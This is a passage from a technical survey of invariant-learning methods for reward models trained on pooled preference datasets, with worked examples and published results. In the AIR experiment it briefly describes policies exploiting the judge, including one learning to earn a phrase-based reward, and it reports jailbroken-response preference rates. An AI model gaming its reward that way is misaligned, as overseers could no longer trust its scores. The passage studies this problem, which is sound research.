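These penalties are weak. IRMv1 needed a strength above 400 to outweigh the benefit of using length on HH-RLHF and SHP, and the search over V-REx penalty strengths started at 100. If judges differed this much in how carefully they chose, a penalty would therefore discard quality at a much lower strength than it needs to remove a shortcut like length.

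After the switch, the reward model's agreement with the labels falls from 90 to 75 percent in A and rises from 70 to 75 percent in B. The loss in true quality is larger. If length and quality are independent given the label, the longer response is the better one in only 70 percent of A's pairs and 60 percent of B's.

Giving the reward model both features does not help. Under the same independence assumption, pooled training gives quality a weight of 1.39 and length a weight of 1.10, so the higher-quality response scores higher whenever the two features conflict. Strict IRMv1 keeps length at 1.10 but reduces the weight on quality to zero.

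### V-REx and anchors in policy training

A penalty did similar damage in an experiment by Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*. They trained a policy, Qwen-2.5-14B, and their environments were different versions of the same harmful request, moral dilemma or math problem. Some versions, which they call anchors, were questions with answers that a program could check, such as multiple-choice questions. The others were open-ended, including jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around safety training), and a language model judged most of the answers.

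The researchers used two training algorithms. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those with above-average reward. GSPO is a variant that works with whole sequences. The table shows group accuracy, the percentage of tasks on which the model got every version right. They built the "new" test tasks with different models and procedures than the "familiar" ones.

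| Test tasks | GRPO | GRPO + V-REx | GRPO + AIR | GSPO | GSPO + V-REx | GSPO + AIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, familiar | 71.15 | 35.40 | 84.62 | 70.19 | 33.20 | 98.08 |
| Moral reasoning, familiar | 34.31 | 7.15 | 59.85 | 40.15 | 10.80 | 65.69 |
| Math, familiar | 64.60 | 60.71 | 63.72 | 65.49 | 58.94 | 68.14 |
| Safety, new | 13.73 | 8.82 | 60.78 | 16.67 | 12.75 | 63.73 |
| Moral reasoning, new | 14.71 | 3.68 | 47.79 | 19.12 | 11.76 | 49.26 |
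| Math, new | 40.71 | 42.48 | 61.06 | 54.87 | 45.13 | 51.33 |

With GRPO, V-REx halved group accuracy on familiar safety tasks and cut it by about four-fifths on moral reasoning, but lowered it by only 4 points on math. Wang and colleagues attribute this pattern to how reliable the rewards are. The policy does better on anchors than on the other versions, so V-REx can shrink the gap by making the policy worse on anchors. In math, a program can check most answers, so the versions differ less.

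Their alternative, anchor invariance regularization (AIR), pushes only on the open-ended versions:

$$\Omega_{\text{AIR}} = \sum_{c \neq \text{anchor}} \Big(R_c - \mathrm{sg}\big[R_{\text{anchor}}\big]\Big)^2$$

R_c is the risk on version c, here the negative of the average reward. The stop-gradient operator sg treats the anchor's risk as a fixed number, so the penalty's gradient doesn't push the policy to do worse on the anchor. The penalty pushes an open-ended version's reward up when it is below the anchor's and down when it is above, on the theory that a policy scoring higher than the anchor is probably exploiting the judge.

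AIR improved group accuracy in ten of the twelve comparisons, with small losses on math in the other two. In a further test, the researchers replaced the judge with a rule that gave full reward for phrases such as "I am sorry". Both GRPO and GRPO with AIR learned to earn this reward, but only the version with AIR also learned to behave safely, according to a stricter judge.

The comparison with V-REx is less conclusive than it appears from these numbers. Wang and colleagues tried a range of strengths for AIR, plotted accuracy on both sets of test tasks and settled on 0.0008. They don't report what strength they used for V-REx or how they chose it. Their theorem shows that V-REx can improve its objective by doing worse on the anchor if its strength exceeds 1 divided by the gap in risk. Rewards run from −2 to 3.75, so the gap is at most 5.75 and the strength would have to be at least 0.17,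 over 200 times the value for AIR. Unless the training code scales the terms differently from the formula, either V-REx ran at a much higher strength than AIR, and a weaker penalty might have done less damage, or it failed for another reason.

The six V-REx accuracies on familiar tasks are also odd because they don't correspond to whole numbers of tasks. For example, 35.40 percent of 104 is 36.8. Every other group accuracy in the table does correspond to a whole number, such as 74 out of 104 for safety with GRPO. The six could be averages over several runs. V-REx also lowered five of the six accuracies on new tasks, which don't have this problem, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

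An anchor would not solve the problem for preference labels. Suppose a developer in the quality example trusts source A and anchors on it with a strength of 10. The quality scale settles near 0.95, close to the 0.85 that suits B. B's labels are noisy, so its loss cannot fall below 0.61. The gap therefore never closes, and the penalty keeps adding weight to B, the less reliable source. A policy, by contrast, can in principle earn as much reward on open-ended prompts as on anchors.

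### Modeling the source

If sources apply different standards, a developer can let the reward model represent them, for example by sharing most of the network and giving each source its own final layer, or head. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) builds a two-headed model of this kind for HH-RLHF and compares it with a single-output model and an adversarially trained one. It varies how often the labeling objective fails to match the type of prompt, since more frequent mismatches make the prompt a less reliable guide to the standard. A model can also have multiple heads when the sources aren't known in advance. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) derives many heads from one fixed network and adapts them to new preferences at test time.

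Another way to handle different standards is to describe the standard in the model's input. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a single reward model that receives a different system prompt for each kind of preference. The model was trained on up to 2.4 million pairs from areas such as dialogue, mathematics and coding. *ComPO* (2024) applies the same idea to a policy by including the name of a Reddit forum in its input, since users of different forums may prefer different answers from the same pair.

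Current reward models are not very good at following a standard stated in the prompt. For each case, Zhou and Li wrote four responses in different styles, then a prompt to suit each response. One prompt about armed robbery asks for a precise legal definition, and another asks for an explanation to teenagers at a safety workshop. The best of 24 reward models ranked the matching response above another in 70 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. Training with source descriptions might help them do better.

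Source-specific models also leave open which standard to use after training. A new user's prompt does not come from HH-RLHF or Reddit, so the developer has to choose which head or description to apply. Separate heads do not remove shortcuts either, because a head for SHP can learn Reddit users' taste for slang as easily as their judgment of good advice.

### Hidden context

Sometimes nobody recorded which standard a judge applied. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input. They prove that, with unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory:

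$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a, b)$$

Here 𝒜 is the set of responses, and p(a, b) is the probability, averaged over hidden contexts, that a judge prefers a to b. This average depends on how many judges prefer a response, not how strongly they prefer it. In the paper's example, most users of a college-advice chatbot have high incomes and would rather not read about grants for poorer students. The reward model learns to avoid the topic, although the information matters greatly to the low-income minority. When developers pool datasets, those with more pairs give their standards more weight.

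Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each response a mean score μ and a standard deviation s. If judges prefer response a to response b, the loss is

$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They also tried a version that gives probabilities for a fixed list of scores. The spread of the scores reveals hidden context. On the helpful part of HH-RLHF, differences between responses explained 89 percent of the variance in scores, and on the harmless part 77 percent. On the two combined, the figure was only 53 percent, so the method detected the conflicting instructions without knowing which pair came from which part.

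They then tested how often each reward model scored a jailbroken response higher than a safe one, and how often it ranked ordinary helpfulness pairs correctly.

| Training data | Reward model | Helpfulness pairs ranked correctly (%) | Jailbroken response preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful part | Standard | 72.6 | 52.4 |
| Harmless part | Standard | 49.5 | 3.7 |
| Both parts | Standard | 68.2 | 25.1 |
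| Both parts | Mean and spread | 68.4 | 30.5 |
| Both parts | Mean and spread, cautious | 66.4 | 20.3 |
| Both parts | List of scores | 66.2 | 32.1 |
| Both parts | List of scores, cautious | 66.2 | 13.4 |

Without the cautious rule, both versions preferred jailbroken responses more often than the standard model did, so modeling the distribution did not help by itself. The improvement came from the rule, which scores each response at the 1st percentile of its distribution and so penalizes responses that satisfy one standard but violate the other. The data does not determine which rule to use, so the developer has to choose it.

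### Adapting to a new judge

A reward model could also infer a new judge's standard from a few examples. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, study a simplified transformer that receives N labeled comparisons from the new judge along with the pair it has to score. It predicts that the judge will prefer the second response with probability

$$\sigma\!\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} z_l\,\Delta\varphi_l^{\top}\, U\, \Delta\varphi_q\Big)$$

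Here Δφ_l is the difference in features between the two responses in example l, z_l is 1 or −1 depending on which response the judge chose, and Δφ_q is the difference for the new pair. U is a matrix learned in training and fixed afterward. Sun and colleagues prove that for some judges the prediction stays wrong even with unlimited examples.

The quality example shows why. With one feature equal to 1 or −1, the average of z_l Δφ_l is 0.8 for a judge from source A and 0.4 for one from B. The correct scales are 2.20 and 0.85, which are not proportional to those averages. If we choose the multiplier that converts B's average to its correct scale and apply it to A, the predicted rate at which A's judge chooses the better response is 84 percent, but the true rate is 90 percent.

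The paper concludes that binary labels are not enough even for expressive transformers and proposes adding response times, which carry information about how strong a preference is. But the proof covers only a single layer with linear attention. Ordinary logistic regression on the same labels would recover both scales, so a more flexible network might not need response times. Response times would also be hard to obtain for existing data, since Reddit doesn't record how long voters took to decide.

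### Could a shared core of quality survive?

Supporters of invariance can reply that careless judges do not have a different standard. If the reward model accounts for how sharply and how carefully each source's judges choose, a shared idea of quality may remain. One such model is

$$P_e(\text{first preferred}) = (1 - \varepsilon_e)\,\sigma(s_e d) + \varepsilon_e\,\sigma(-s_e d)$$

where d is the difference in shared reward between the first and second response, s_e is the source's scale, and ε_e is the chance that a label flips at random.

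Giving each source its own scale removes IRMv1's penalty on quality, but it also stops IRMv1 from detecting shortcuts. In the quality example, the average loss falls to 0.468 and the penalty to zero. IRMv1 only checks whether another scale would fit a source better, so the penalty is always zero once every source has its best scale. A length shortcut that works 80 percent of the time in one source and 90 percent in another would pass too. V-REx still compares losses of 0.33 and 0.61, and it switches to length at a penalty strength of about 5.2, barely higher than before. When each source has its own scale, a useful test has to compare the relative weights of features across sources, as gradient matching can.

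Modeling random label flips can reverse which feature an invariance penalty removes. If a quarter of A's labels were flipped at random, their agreement with quality would fall from 90 percent to 70 percent, the rate in B. If B's labels were flipped at that rate, the longer response must have won every time before the flips, because flipping a quarter of those labels leaves 75 percent. After this correction, quality agrees with the labels 90 percent of the time in both sources, while length agrees 75 percent of the time in A and 100 percent in B. An invariance penalty would then remove length and keep quality.

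The same percentages thus support opposite conclusions, depending on whether B's judges are careless or apply a different standard. Asking the same judges to label some pairs twice would help distinguish these cases, because careless judges would contradict themselves more often. The noise also varies within a source. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models predict similar differences in reward whether annotators agree or disagree about a pair, even when the training data includes every annotator's label. A single noise rate per source would not correct this.

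Some evidence favors a shared core of standards. Cui and colleagues trained a reward model only on GPT-4's ratings, and it ranked about two-thirds of the pairs correctly on both HH-RLHF's helpful part and SHP. Bai and colleagues found that large reward models trained on a mixture of their own data and comparisons of summaries did as well on each kind of data as models trained on that kind alone. The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness also affected larger models less. Multiplying the weight of the harmlessness loss by ten reduced helpfulness accuracy by 7.4 percent in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5 percent in one with 52 billion.

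Random flips and positive scales cannot explain every difference between sources, because they can pull a good reward model's accuracy down toward 50 percent but not below it. Bai and colleagues' helpfulness models scored far below 50 percent on harmlessness, so the helpfulness and harmlessness labels follow different standards.

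## What should count as an environment

A developer chooses how to divide the data into the environments that an invariance penalty compares, and this choice determines which features the penalty removes. The case for the penalty depends on finding a division in which shortcuts vary across environments while the labeling rule stays fixed. Supporters of source-specific models doubt that existing preference data can be divided this way.

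### What a good division needs

In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) express the two main requirements in terms of prediction. Knowing which environment an example comes from must not improve the predictions of a model that already uses the useful features, but it must improve those of a model that uses only a shortcut. In the earlier example, where the longer response wins 80 percent of the time in one dataset and 90 percent in the other, knowing the dataset lowers the best possible loss for a model that uses only length by 0.010. For HH-RLHF and SHP the reduction is only 0.0006, so these two datasets barely meet the second requirement for length.

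Pooled training can learn a fully shared labeling rule without an invariance penalty, so the most useful environments are those whose judges differ only in how much weight they give to shortcuts. Their labels should also be about equally reliable. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier work on invariance relied on this, but that the reliability of preference signals varies with context.

The environments should also contain similar prompts. If one contains cooking questions and another legal questions, a feature may predict preferences differently simply because the subjects differ. Finally, each environment needs enough pairs to detect a difference between them. The longer response wins 3.4 percentage points more often in SHP than in HH-RLHF. Each environment needs about 1,650 pairs for a gap of that size to be twice its standard error, and four times as many for a gap half as large.

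### Candidate divisions

The table compares six ways of dividing preference data. Some entries are judgments from how people collected the data, not measurements.

| Division | Do shortcuts vary? | Same labeling rule? | Similar prompts? | Size of each part | Verdict and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole datasets | Yes, and some cues reverse | No | No | Ample | Poor, because almost everything changes at once |
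| HH-RLHF collection rounds, helpfulness only | Probably, because the response models changed | Mostly, but the workers changed | Mostly | 22,000 to 52,000 pairs | Best existing option, because the task stayed the same |
| SHP forums | Probably | Doubtful, because each forum has its own voters | No | About 21,000 pairs on average | Weak, because subject and voters change together |
| UltraFeedback prompt sources | Unclear | Nearly, with one judge and one set of instructions | No | 811 to 20,939 prompts | Weak, because different prompts may call for different answers |
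| Weekly batches from one team | Only if something else changes | Yes, if the team is stable | Yes | About 4,400 pairs in HH-RLHF's last round | Good only if a known change separates the batches |
| Resampling on a known shortcut | Yes, by design | Only if the shortcut is unrelated to quality | Yes | Up to half the dataset | Useful, but only for the chosen shortcut |

Bai and colleagues collected HH-RLHF in three rounds. In the first, people compared replies from a model that imitated a prompted assistant. In the second, the researchers used a reward model to pick each reply from a set of samples, usually 16. In the third, the replies came from models trained with reinforcement learning, which the researchers updated about once a week for five weeks. Comparing how often the longer reply wins in each round would be an easy first check on whether shortcuts vary between rounds.

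A developer who uses these rounds has to separate helpfulness from harmlessness. Harmlessness makes up 49 percent of the comparisons in the first round, 4 percent in the next and none in the last, so a penalty on whole rounds would mostly compare two sets of instructions. The team that made the helpfulness comparisons also changed. Bai and colleagues think the quality of their workers probably improved over time. At one stage, about 20 people had produced about 80 percent of the data, so a few arrivals or departures could have changed the labeling rule.

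Weekly batches from a stable team avoid most of these problems, but if nothing changes from week to week, they are no better than random pieces of one dataset. A change in the mix of people is enough to break the shared rule. Suppose medical experts prefer the more technical of two answers 80 percent of the time, and other workers 40 percent. If the share of experts rises from 20 to 50 percent, the technical answer's win rate rises from 48 to 60 percent, although nobody's preferences have changed. Grunenwald and colleagues describe the general case, in which each cause still affects the label in the same way, but the best predictor changes because a hidden cause has become more common.

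The same judge labels responses from all of UltraFeedback's prompt sources, but Cui and colleagues chose the sources to test different abilities. TruthfulQA and FalseQA test truthfulness, for example, while FLAN covers a wide range of language tasks. TruthfulQA and FLAN also come with reference answers that make honesty easier to judge, so their labels may be more reliable. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports results from training a language model on the prompts from one source at a time. ShareGPT and FLAN each supplied about 20,000 prompts, but the ShareGPT model scored 87.5 on safety and 43.9 on coding, compared with 91.3 and 46.3 for the FLAN model. Models evidently learn different things from the sources, but that doesn't mean the sources contain different shortcuts.

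Dividing SHP by forum produces environments that differ in both subject and voters. They may also differ in how reliable their preferences are. According to SHP's page on Hugging Face, busier forums have more high-scoring comments, and a preference based on many votes is probably more reliable than one based on a few.

### Why whole datasets are hard to interpret

Moving from HH-RLHF to SHP replaces crowdworkers with Reddit voters, chatbot requests with forum posts, and written instructions with voters' own reasons for voting. It also replaces responses written by language models with responses written by people, as *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) points out. UltraFeedback's responses come from another set of models, which according to *AIR* (2025) range from GPT-4 to open models such as Falcon.

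The IRM penalty can detect that a feature predicts preferences differently in two datasets, but not why. For example, slang helps a comment on Reddit but hurts a reply in HH-RLHF. Reddit voters may like slang more than crowdworkers do, people may use it more skillfully than chatbots, it may suit Reddit's more casual questions, or the crowdworkers' instructions may have made them stricter about tone. Removing slang as a feature might help the reward model if the two groups only differ in taste, but if slang suits casual questions, removing it would discard something true about what makes a good reply.

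More data of the same kind would not settle this. If prompts, writers, labelers and instructions each had only two versions, there would be 16 combinations, and a pair of datasets would cover only two. Asking HH-RLHF's crowdworkers to judge Reddit comments would add a third combination and show how much of the difference between the datasets comes from the labelers and their instructions.

### When labelers write the prompts

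Kobalczyk and van der Schaar analyze a related problem in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. When people write their own prompts and then judge the replies, their aims affect both, which makes those aims a confounder. In HH-RLHF, the helpfulness and harmlessness tasks used different kinds of prompts, so the data contains almost nothing about how a judge of helpfulness would rank two replies to a harmful request.

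To predict such judgments, a reward model needs overlap, meaning that judges with each aim see every relevant kind of prompt and response. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar experimented on a version of HH-RLHF to which other researchers had added artificial labels for the missing combinations. When aim and prompt type always matched in the training data, as they do in the original dataset, all three of their models ranked just under 55 percent of the mismatched pairs correctly, even though each model was given the judge's aim. Accuracy improved as they added mismatched pairs to the training data. A separate output for each aim also helped, as did an extra objective that discouraged the model from encoding prompt type.

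Overlap also matters within a single dataset. In another experiment, they labeled UltraFeedback pairs with a known reward that was one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following. They varied the correlation between these two qualities in the training data and tested the reward models on pairs where the correlation was negative. Accuracy on those pairs fell from 64.5 percent with no training correlation to 57.8 percent with a correlation of 0.9. On pairs like the training data, it fell only from 69.3 to 67.6 percent. The actual correlation in UltraFeedback is 0.63.

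An invariance penalty that treated helpfulness and harmlessness as environments would face the same gap in the data. Labelers reject refusals in one part of the data and prefer them in the other, but the penalty cannot separate the effect of the aim from that of the prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend assigning prompts to labelers at random. They also note that weaker assumptions may suffice with data from several environments, but leave reward learning across several datasets to future work.

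### Inferring environments

If no recorded division is good enough, a developer could use an algorithm to search for a better one. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020) propose a three-step method for this in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*.

1. Train a reference model on the pooled data.
2. Keep it fixed and divide the examples into two environments that make its IRMv1 penalty as large as possible.
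3. Train a new model from scratch, using these environments with IRM or Group DRO.

For preference pairs, the middle step amounts to maximizing

$$\sum_{e=1}^{2}\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(e)\, m_i\,\sigma(-m_i)\Big)^2$$

where m_i is the reference model's margin on pair i, N the number of pairs and q_i(e) the probability that the method assigns the pair to environment e. Correctly ranked pairs contribute positive terms and wrongly ranked pairs negative ones. At the best pooled scale all these terms add up to zero, so the sum is largest when one environment contains every correctly ranked pair and the other every wrongly ranked pair.

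This works well if the reference model relies on a shortcut. If it scores only length, the longer response wins every pair in one environment and loses every pair in the other, which is strong evidence against length. But if the reference model has learned to recognize quality, it misranks the pairs where the label disagrees with quality, often because the judge made a mistake. Quality then appears to reverse between the environments, and the penalty removes it. Cui and colleagues' pooled reward model misranked 29 percent of HH-RLHF's helpfulness pairs. Many of those pairs probably have doubtful labels, since Anthropic's own researchers often disagreed with the workers.

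Creager and colleagues found the same dependence on the reference model in Colored MNIST. With the usual 25 percent of labels flipped, the pooled model learned color, and their method reached 68.4 percent test accuracy, versus 65.5 percent for IRM with the original environments. With fewer than 10 percent flipped, the pooled model learned shape and the method failed. On CivilComments, the method raised accuracy on the worst group from 61.6 to 67.0 percent, although they used group labels in the validation data to tune every method. On a bird photograph task, a reference model that had not finished training worked better, probably because models learn easy shortcuts first.

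Zheng and colleagues also infer the groups in their group invariant learning, but from a policy's returns. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) describes a method that alternately updates the environments and the invariant model, so that each can improve the other.

### Why pooled data is not enough

Lin and colleagues prove that no method can infer the right environments from inputs and labels alone without assumptions. Their example also applies to preference pairs. Suppose that in a mixed dataset the more accurate response wins 75 percent of the time, the longer response wins 85 percent of the time, and the two features are independent given the label. At least two pairs of sources could have produced this mixture.

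| Stable feature | More accurate response wins, source A / source B (%) | Longer response wins, source A / source B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75 / 75 | 80 / 90 |
| Length | 80 / 70 | 85 / 85 |

The mixed data is identical in both cases, so IRM needs source labels to keep accuracy in one and length in the other. Lin and colleagues show that any such mixture could also have come from another process with different stable features.

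They confirmed this with images, using Colored MNIST and a version in which color is the stable feature and shape the shortcut.

| Method | Uses environment labels | Test accuracy, shape stable (%) | Test accuracy, color stable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Environment inference | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

Environment inference succeeds on the original task because the pooled model happens to learn the shortcut. When the pooled model learns the stable feature, the same procedure turns a good model into a bad one. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) reports a matching impossibility result for graph data, where two inference methods did worse than pooled training.

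Extra information about each example can make the problem solvable. The method that Lin and colleagues propose, also called ZIN, learns a function ρ that assigns examples to K environments using only side information z, such as the time of collection:

$$\min_{w,\Phi}\ \max_{\rho,\,w_1,\dots,w_K}\ R(w\circ\Phi) + \lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[R_k(w\circ\Phi) - R_k(w_k\circ\Phi)\Big]$$

R is the average loss on all the data, and R_k is the part from environment k, with each example weighted by ρ_k(z). The bracketed term measures how much the loss in an environment would fall if it had its own final layer w_k. The function ρ is trained to divide the data so that these reductions are as large as possible, while the model is trained to learn features that keep them small. Because ρ does not take the labels or the reference model's mistakes as input, it cannot simply group the wrongly ranked pairs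 together.

Side information must not affect the label except through the useful features. The collection date qualifies if the team is stable, and so does the name of the model that wrote a response if judges don't see it. The judge's identity fails if judges have different standards. The posting time of a Reddit comment also fails, because earlier comments collect more votes regardless of quality. In a test on satellite images, Lin and colleagues reached 66.1 percent accuracy on a new continent using location as side information and 62.5 percent using climate, which they think directly helps to predict the label. Pooled training reached 58.3 percent.

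The side information also has to reveal the shortcut. In a task where gender was a shortcut for recognizing smiles, ZIN's worst-group accuracy was 47.6 percent with one facial attribute as side information, no better than pooled training. It rose to 67.3 percent with seven attributes, while IRM with gender labels reached 75.0 percent. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization* (Wang, Lai and Zhong, 2025) extends ZIN's objective by also learning the penalty strength. Wang and colleagues attribute earlier failures partly to training environments that differ too little, and a better penalty strength cannot make those environments differ more.

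### Building environments by resampling

A developer who already suspects a particular shortcut can create environments where its strength differs. Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t*, did this for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. One known shortcut in this task relies on negation, because a second sentence that contains a negation often contradicts the first.

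1. Train a model that sees only the shortcut, in this case only the second sentence.
2. Sort the examples into those where this model is confident and right, those where it is confident and wrong, and those where it has little idea. Discard the examples where its top two answers are close.
3. Sample two environments of equal size, so that among the confident predictions 70 percent are right in one environment and 90 percent in the other.

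With BERT, a pretrained language model, IRM raised accuracy from 62.6 to 65.1 percent on examples where the shortcut misleads. It lowered accuracy from 97.4 to 91.4 percent where the shortcut works and from 84.5 to 82.6 percent where the shortcut gives no information. The resampling also left only about 305,000 of the dataset's 549,000 examples. IRM did best when the shortcut was strong and affected many examples, and the training set was large. Otherwise pooled training tended to do better, and some IRM runs collapsed to near-chance accuracy.

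Grunenwald and colleagues cite this study as a test of natural text genres, but its main experiments use environments the researchers built, so the study is not evidence about divisions that already exist in the data.

The same procedure is easy to apply to length in preference pairs, but the target percentages determine how much data is discarded. In HH-RLHF, the longer response wins 58.9 percent of the time. Building two equal-sized environments where it wins 70 and 90 percent of the time would discard 64 percent of the pairs in which the shorter response wins, which are the pairs that best teach a reward model not to rely on length. Targets of 49 and 69 percent keep the same 20-point gap and use nearly all the data.

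Resampling can also change how often useful features agree with the label. Suppose quality agrees with the label in 85 percent of the pairs where the longer response wins and in 49 percent of the rest, because longer responses are often better. If the longer response wins in 49 percent of pairs in one environment and 69 percent in another, quality agrees with the label in 67 and 74 percent of pairs, respectively. A penalty meant to reduce reliance on length would therefore also reduce reliance on quality, though less strongly.

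An invariance penalty is attractive mainly because it might find shortcuts nobody thought of, and that advantage is lost when the developer has to name the shortcut first. Dranker and colleagues tested their models on two outside collections of difficult examples. IRM did no better than pooled training on one and worse on the other, which they think is because these collections contain different shortcuts from the ones they built their environments around. A developer who can name length as a shortcut can also balance the pairs by length or penalize its correlation with the reward, so resampled environments have to outperform these simpler corrections as well as pooled training.

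## How many environments invariant learning needs

Even a good division of the data can produce too few environments. Each environment adds one condition that a shortcut must satisfy, so a few environments can expose only a few shortcuts. Most of the theory assumes unlimited data from every environment, so the only obstacle is the number of environments.

### Counting environments in linear models

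Arjovsky and colleagues proved a result of this kind for linear prediction with squared loss. Their inputs have d dimensions, which mix useful features with shortcuts, and the learned features keep r of those dimensions. The training environments must lie in what they call linear general position:

$$|\mathcal{E}_{tr}| > d - r + \frac{d}{r} \quad \text{and} \quad \dim \operatorname{span}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_e[XX^\top]\,u - \mathbb{E}_e[X\epsilon]\Big\}_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} > d - r \ \text{ for every } u \neq 0$$

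Here X is the input, ϵ is the part of the outcome that the useful features don't explain, and u is the difference between a candidate predictor and the ideal one. The vector in braces is half the gradient of the candidate's loss in environment e. A candidate passes the IRM test only if all these gradients lie in the d − r dimensions that the features discard. If the gradients span more than d − r dimensions, only the ideal predictor can pass.

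Environments chosen at random almost always satisfy the second part, so the real restriction is the number of environments. The formula requires more than 2,002 environments for a linear layer that keeps half of 4,000 features. Arjovsky and colleagues call their theorem pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. They tried to extend it to nonlinear models but could not find a condition they could prove.

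*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, by Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, gives a sharper threshold. In its model, the label is 1 or −1, and both useful features and shortcuts follow normal distributions whose means change sign with the label. The useful features have the same distribution in every environment. The shortcuts have d_e dimensions, and their mean μ_e and variance σ_e² depend on the environment. If there are more than d_e environments and they are not degenerate, IRM finds the best predictor that uses only useful features. If there are d_e or fewer and their shortcut means are linearly independent, some predictor that uses shortcuts also satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower loss than that predictor, so IRM selects it instead.

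To build such a predictor, look for a weighted combination p of the shortcuts that satisfies

$$p \cdot \mu_e = \sigma_e^2\,\tilde\mu \quad \text{for every training environment } e$$

where μ̃ is one fixed number. This is one equation per environment with d_e unknown weights, so a solution exists whenever the number of environments is at most d_e. The best coefficient for a normally distributed feature is twice its mean divided by its variance. For this combination, that is 2μ̃ in every environment, so IRM treats it as a stable feature.

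For example, suppose length and list formatting are independent shortcuts in preference pairs, each with a standard deviation of 1 within a source. The table gives the preferred response's average lead on each shortcut.

| Cue | Source A | Source B | Source C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| List formatting | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| (2 × length + formatting) / √5 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

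Each cue alone varies between sources A and B, so IRM would reject either one. The combination in the last row has the same lead and the same best coefficient, 0.89, in both sources, and it picks the preferred response 67 percent of the time. If IRM trained only on A and B, it would add this combination to any stable features it had found. Source C shows that the combination is not stable, because its best coefficient there is 1.34. No other mixture of the two cues has an equal lead in all three sources.

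Such a combination can increase accuracy substantially. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor that uses only shortcuts can be more accurate in training than the best predictor that uses only useful features. In the example, this happens if the preferred response's true quality exceeds the other's by less than 0.45 standard deviations. Rosenfeld and colleagues also extend their results to V-REx and similar penalties.

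### Predictors that look invariant only in training

For nonlinear models, even a large number of environments may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only useful features near the training data but, like a model from pooled training, uses all features far from it. They define the nearby region by drawing a ball around the average shortcut values for each label in each environment, large enough to contain nearly all of the corresponding examples.

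With 100 shortcut dimensions, balls with a radius only 1.4 times an example's typical distance from the center can leave out as few as 4 in a million training examples. The IRMv1 penalty is then close to zero, because the predictor is ideal on almost every training example. On a source whose shortcut values lie far outside all the balls, the predictor matches the pooled model on almost every example. If the shortcuts also reverse strongly enough there, the predictor can be wrong more than 97 percent of the time.

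The proof shows that such predictors exist. Ordinary training may never find one, but a penalty computed on training examples cannot rule them out. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that if the training environments covered all possible shortcuts, pooled training would probably do well too, so IRM is reliable mainly where developers have little need for it.

### Methods that need fewer environments

Stronger assumptions can reduce the number of environments needed. For the multi-round method in *Iterative Feature Matching*, Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) assume that the useful features have the same distribution given the label in every environment, and that the covariances of the shortcuts vary randomly.

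1. Take a fresh group of environments.
2. Find the largest set of feature directions whose covariance, given the label, is the same throughout the group, and discard the rest.
3. Repeat with another group until only the expected number of useful directions is left, then train a classifier on the pooled data.

Each round removes a constant fraction of the shortcut directions, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of shortcuts. If each round removed half, 1,000 shortcut directions would take about ten rounds. The groups must not overlap, so that a combination that happens to match across one group is unlikely to match across the next. Chen and colleagues prove that even with the added assumptions, both IRM and pooled training can still fail unless there are more environments than shortcut dimensions.

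In *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) locate the shortcuts directly, again assuming that useful features keep the same distribution given the label. One version, ISR-Mean, computes the average input for one label in each environment and removes the directions in which these averages vary, since they can differ only along shortcut directions. Like IRM, it needs one more environment than there are shortcut dimensions. The other version, ISR-Cov, compares covariances. If the spread of the shortcuts differs between two environments, subtracting one covariance matrix from the other reveals all the shortcut directions, so two environments are enough.

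On artificial tasks with five shortcuts, ISR-Mean matched the ideal predictor once it had more than five environments. ISR-Cov needed only two when the tasks met its assumption. Wang and colleagues applied both versions to the features of a trained BERT model on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which negation is a shortcut. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 66.0 percent with pooled training to 72.6 percent with ISR-Mean and 74.2 percent with ISR-Cov. However, the two environments were sentences with and without negation, so Wang and colleagues had to know the shortcut in advance.

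For preference pairs, ISR-Mean would average the difference in features between preferred and rejected responses in each source. Three sources give three averages, which can differ in at most two independent directions, so the method could remove at most two shortcuts. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang and Balasubramaniam, 2023) reduces the requirement to about d_s/k + 1 environments for tasks with k classes and d_s shortcut dimensions. This reduction is unlikely to help here, because swapping the responses in a pair only changes the sign of the average, so the second class adds no information.

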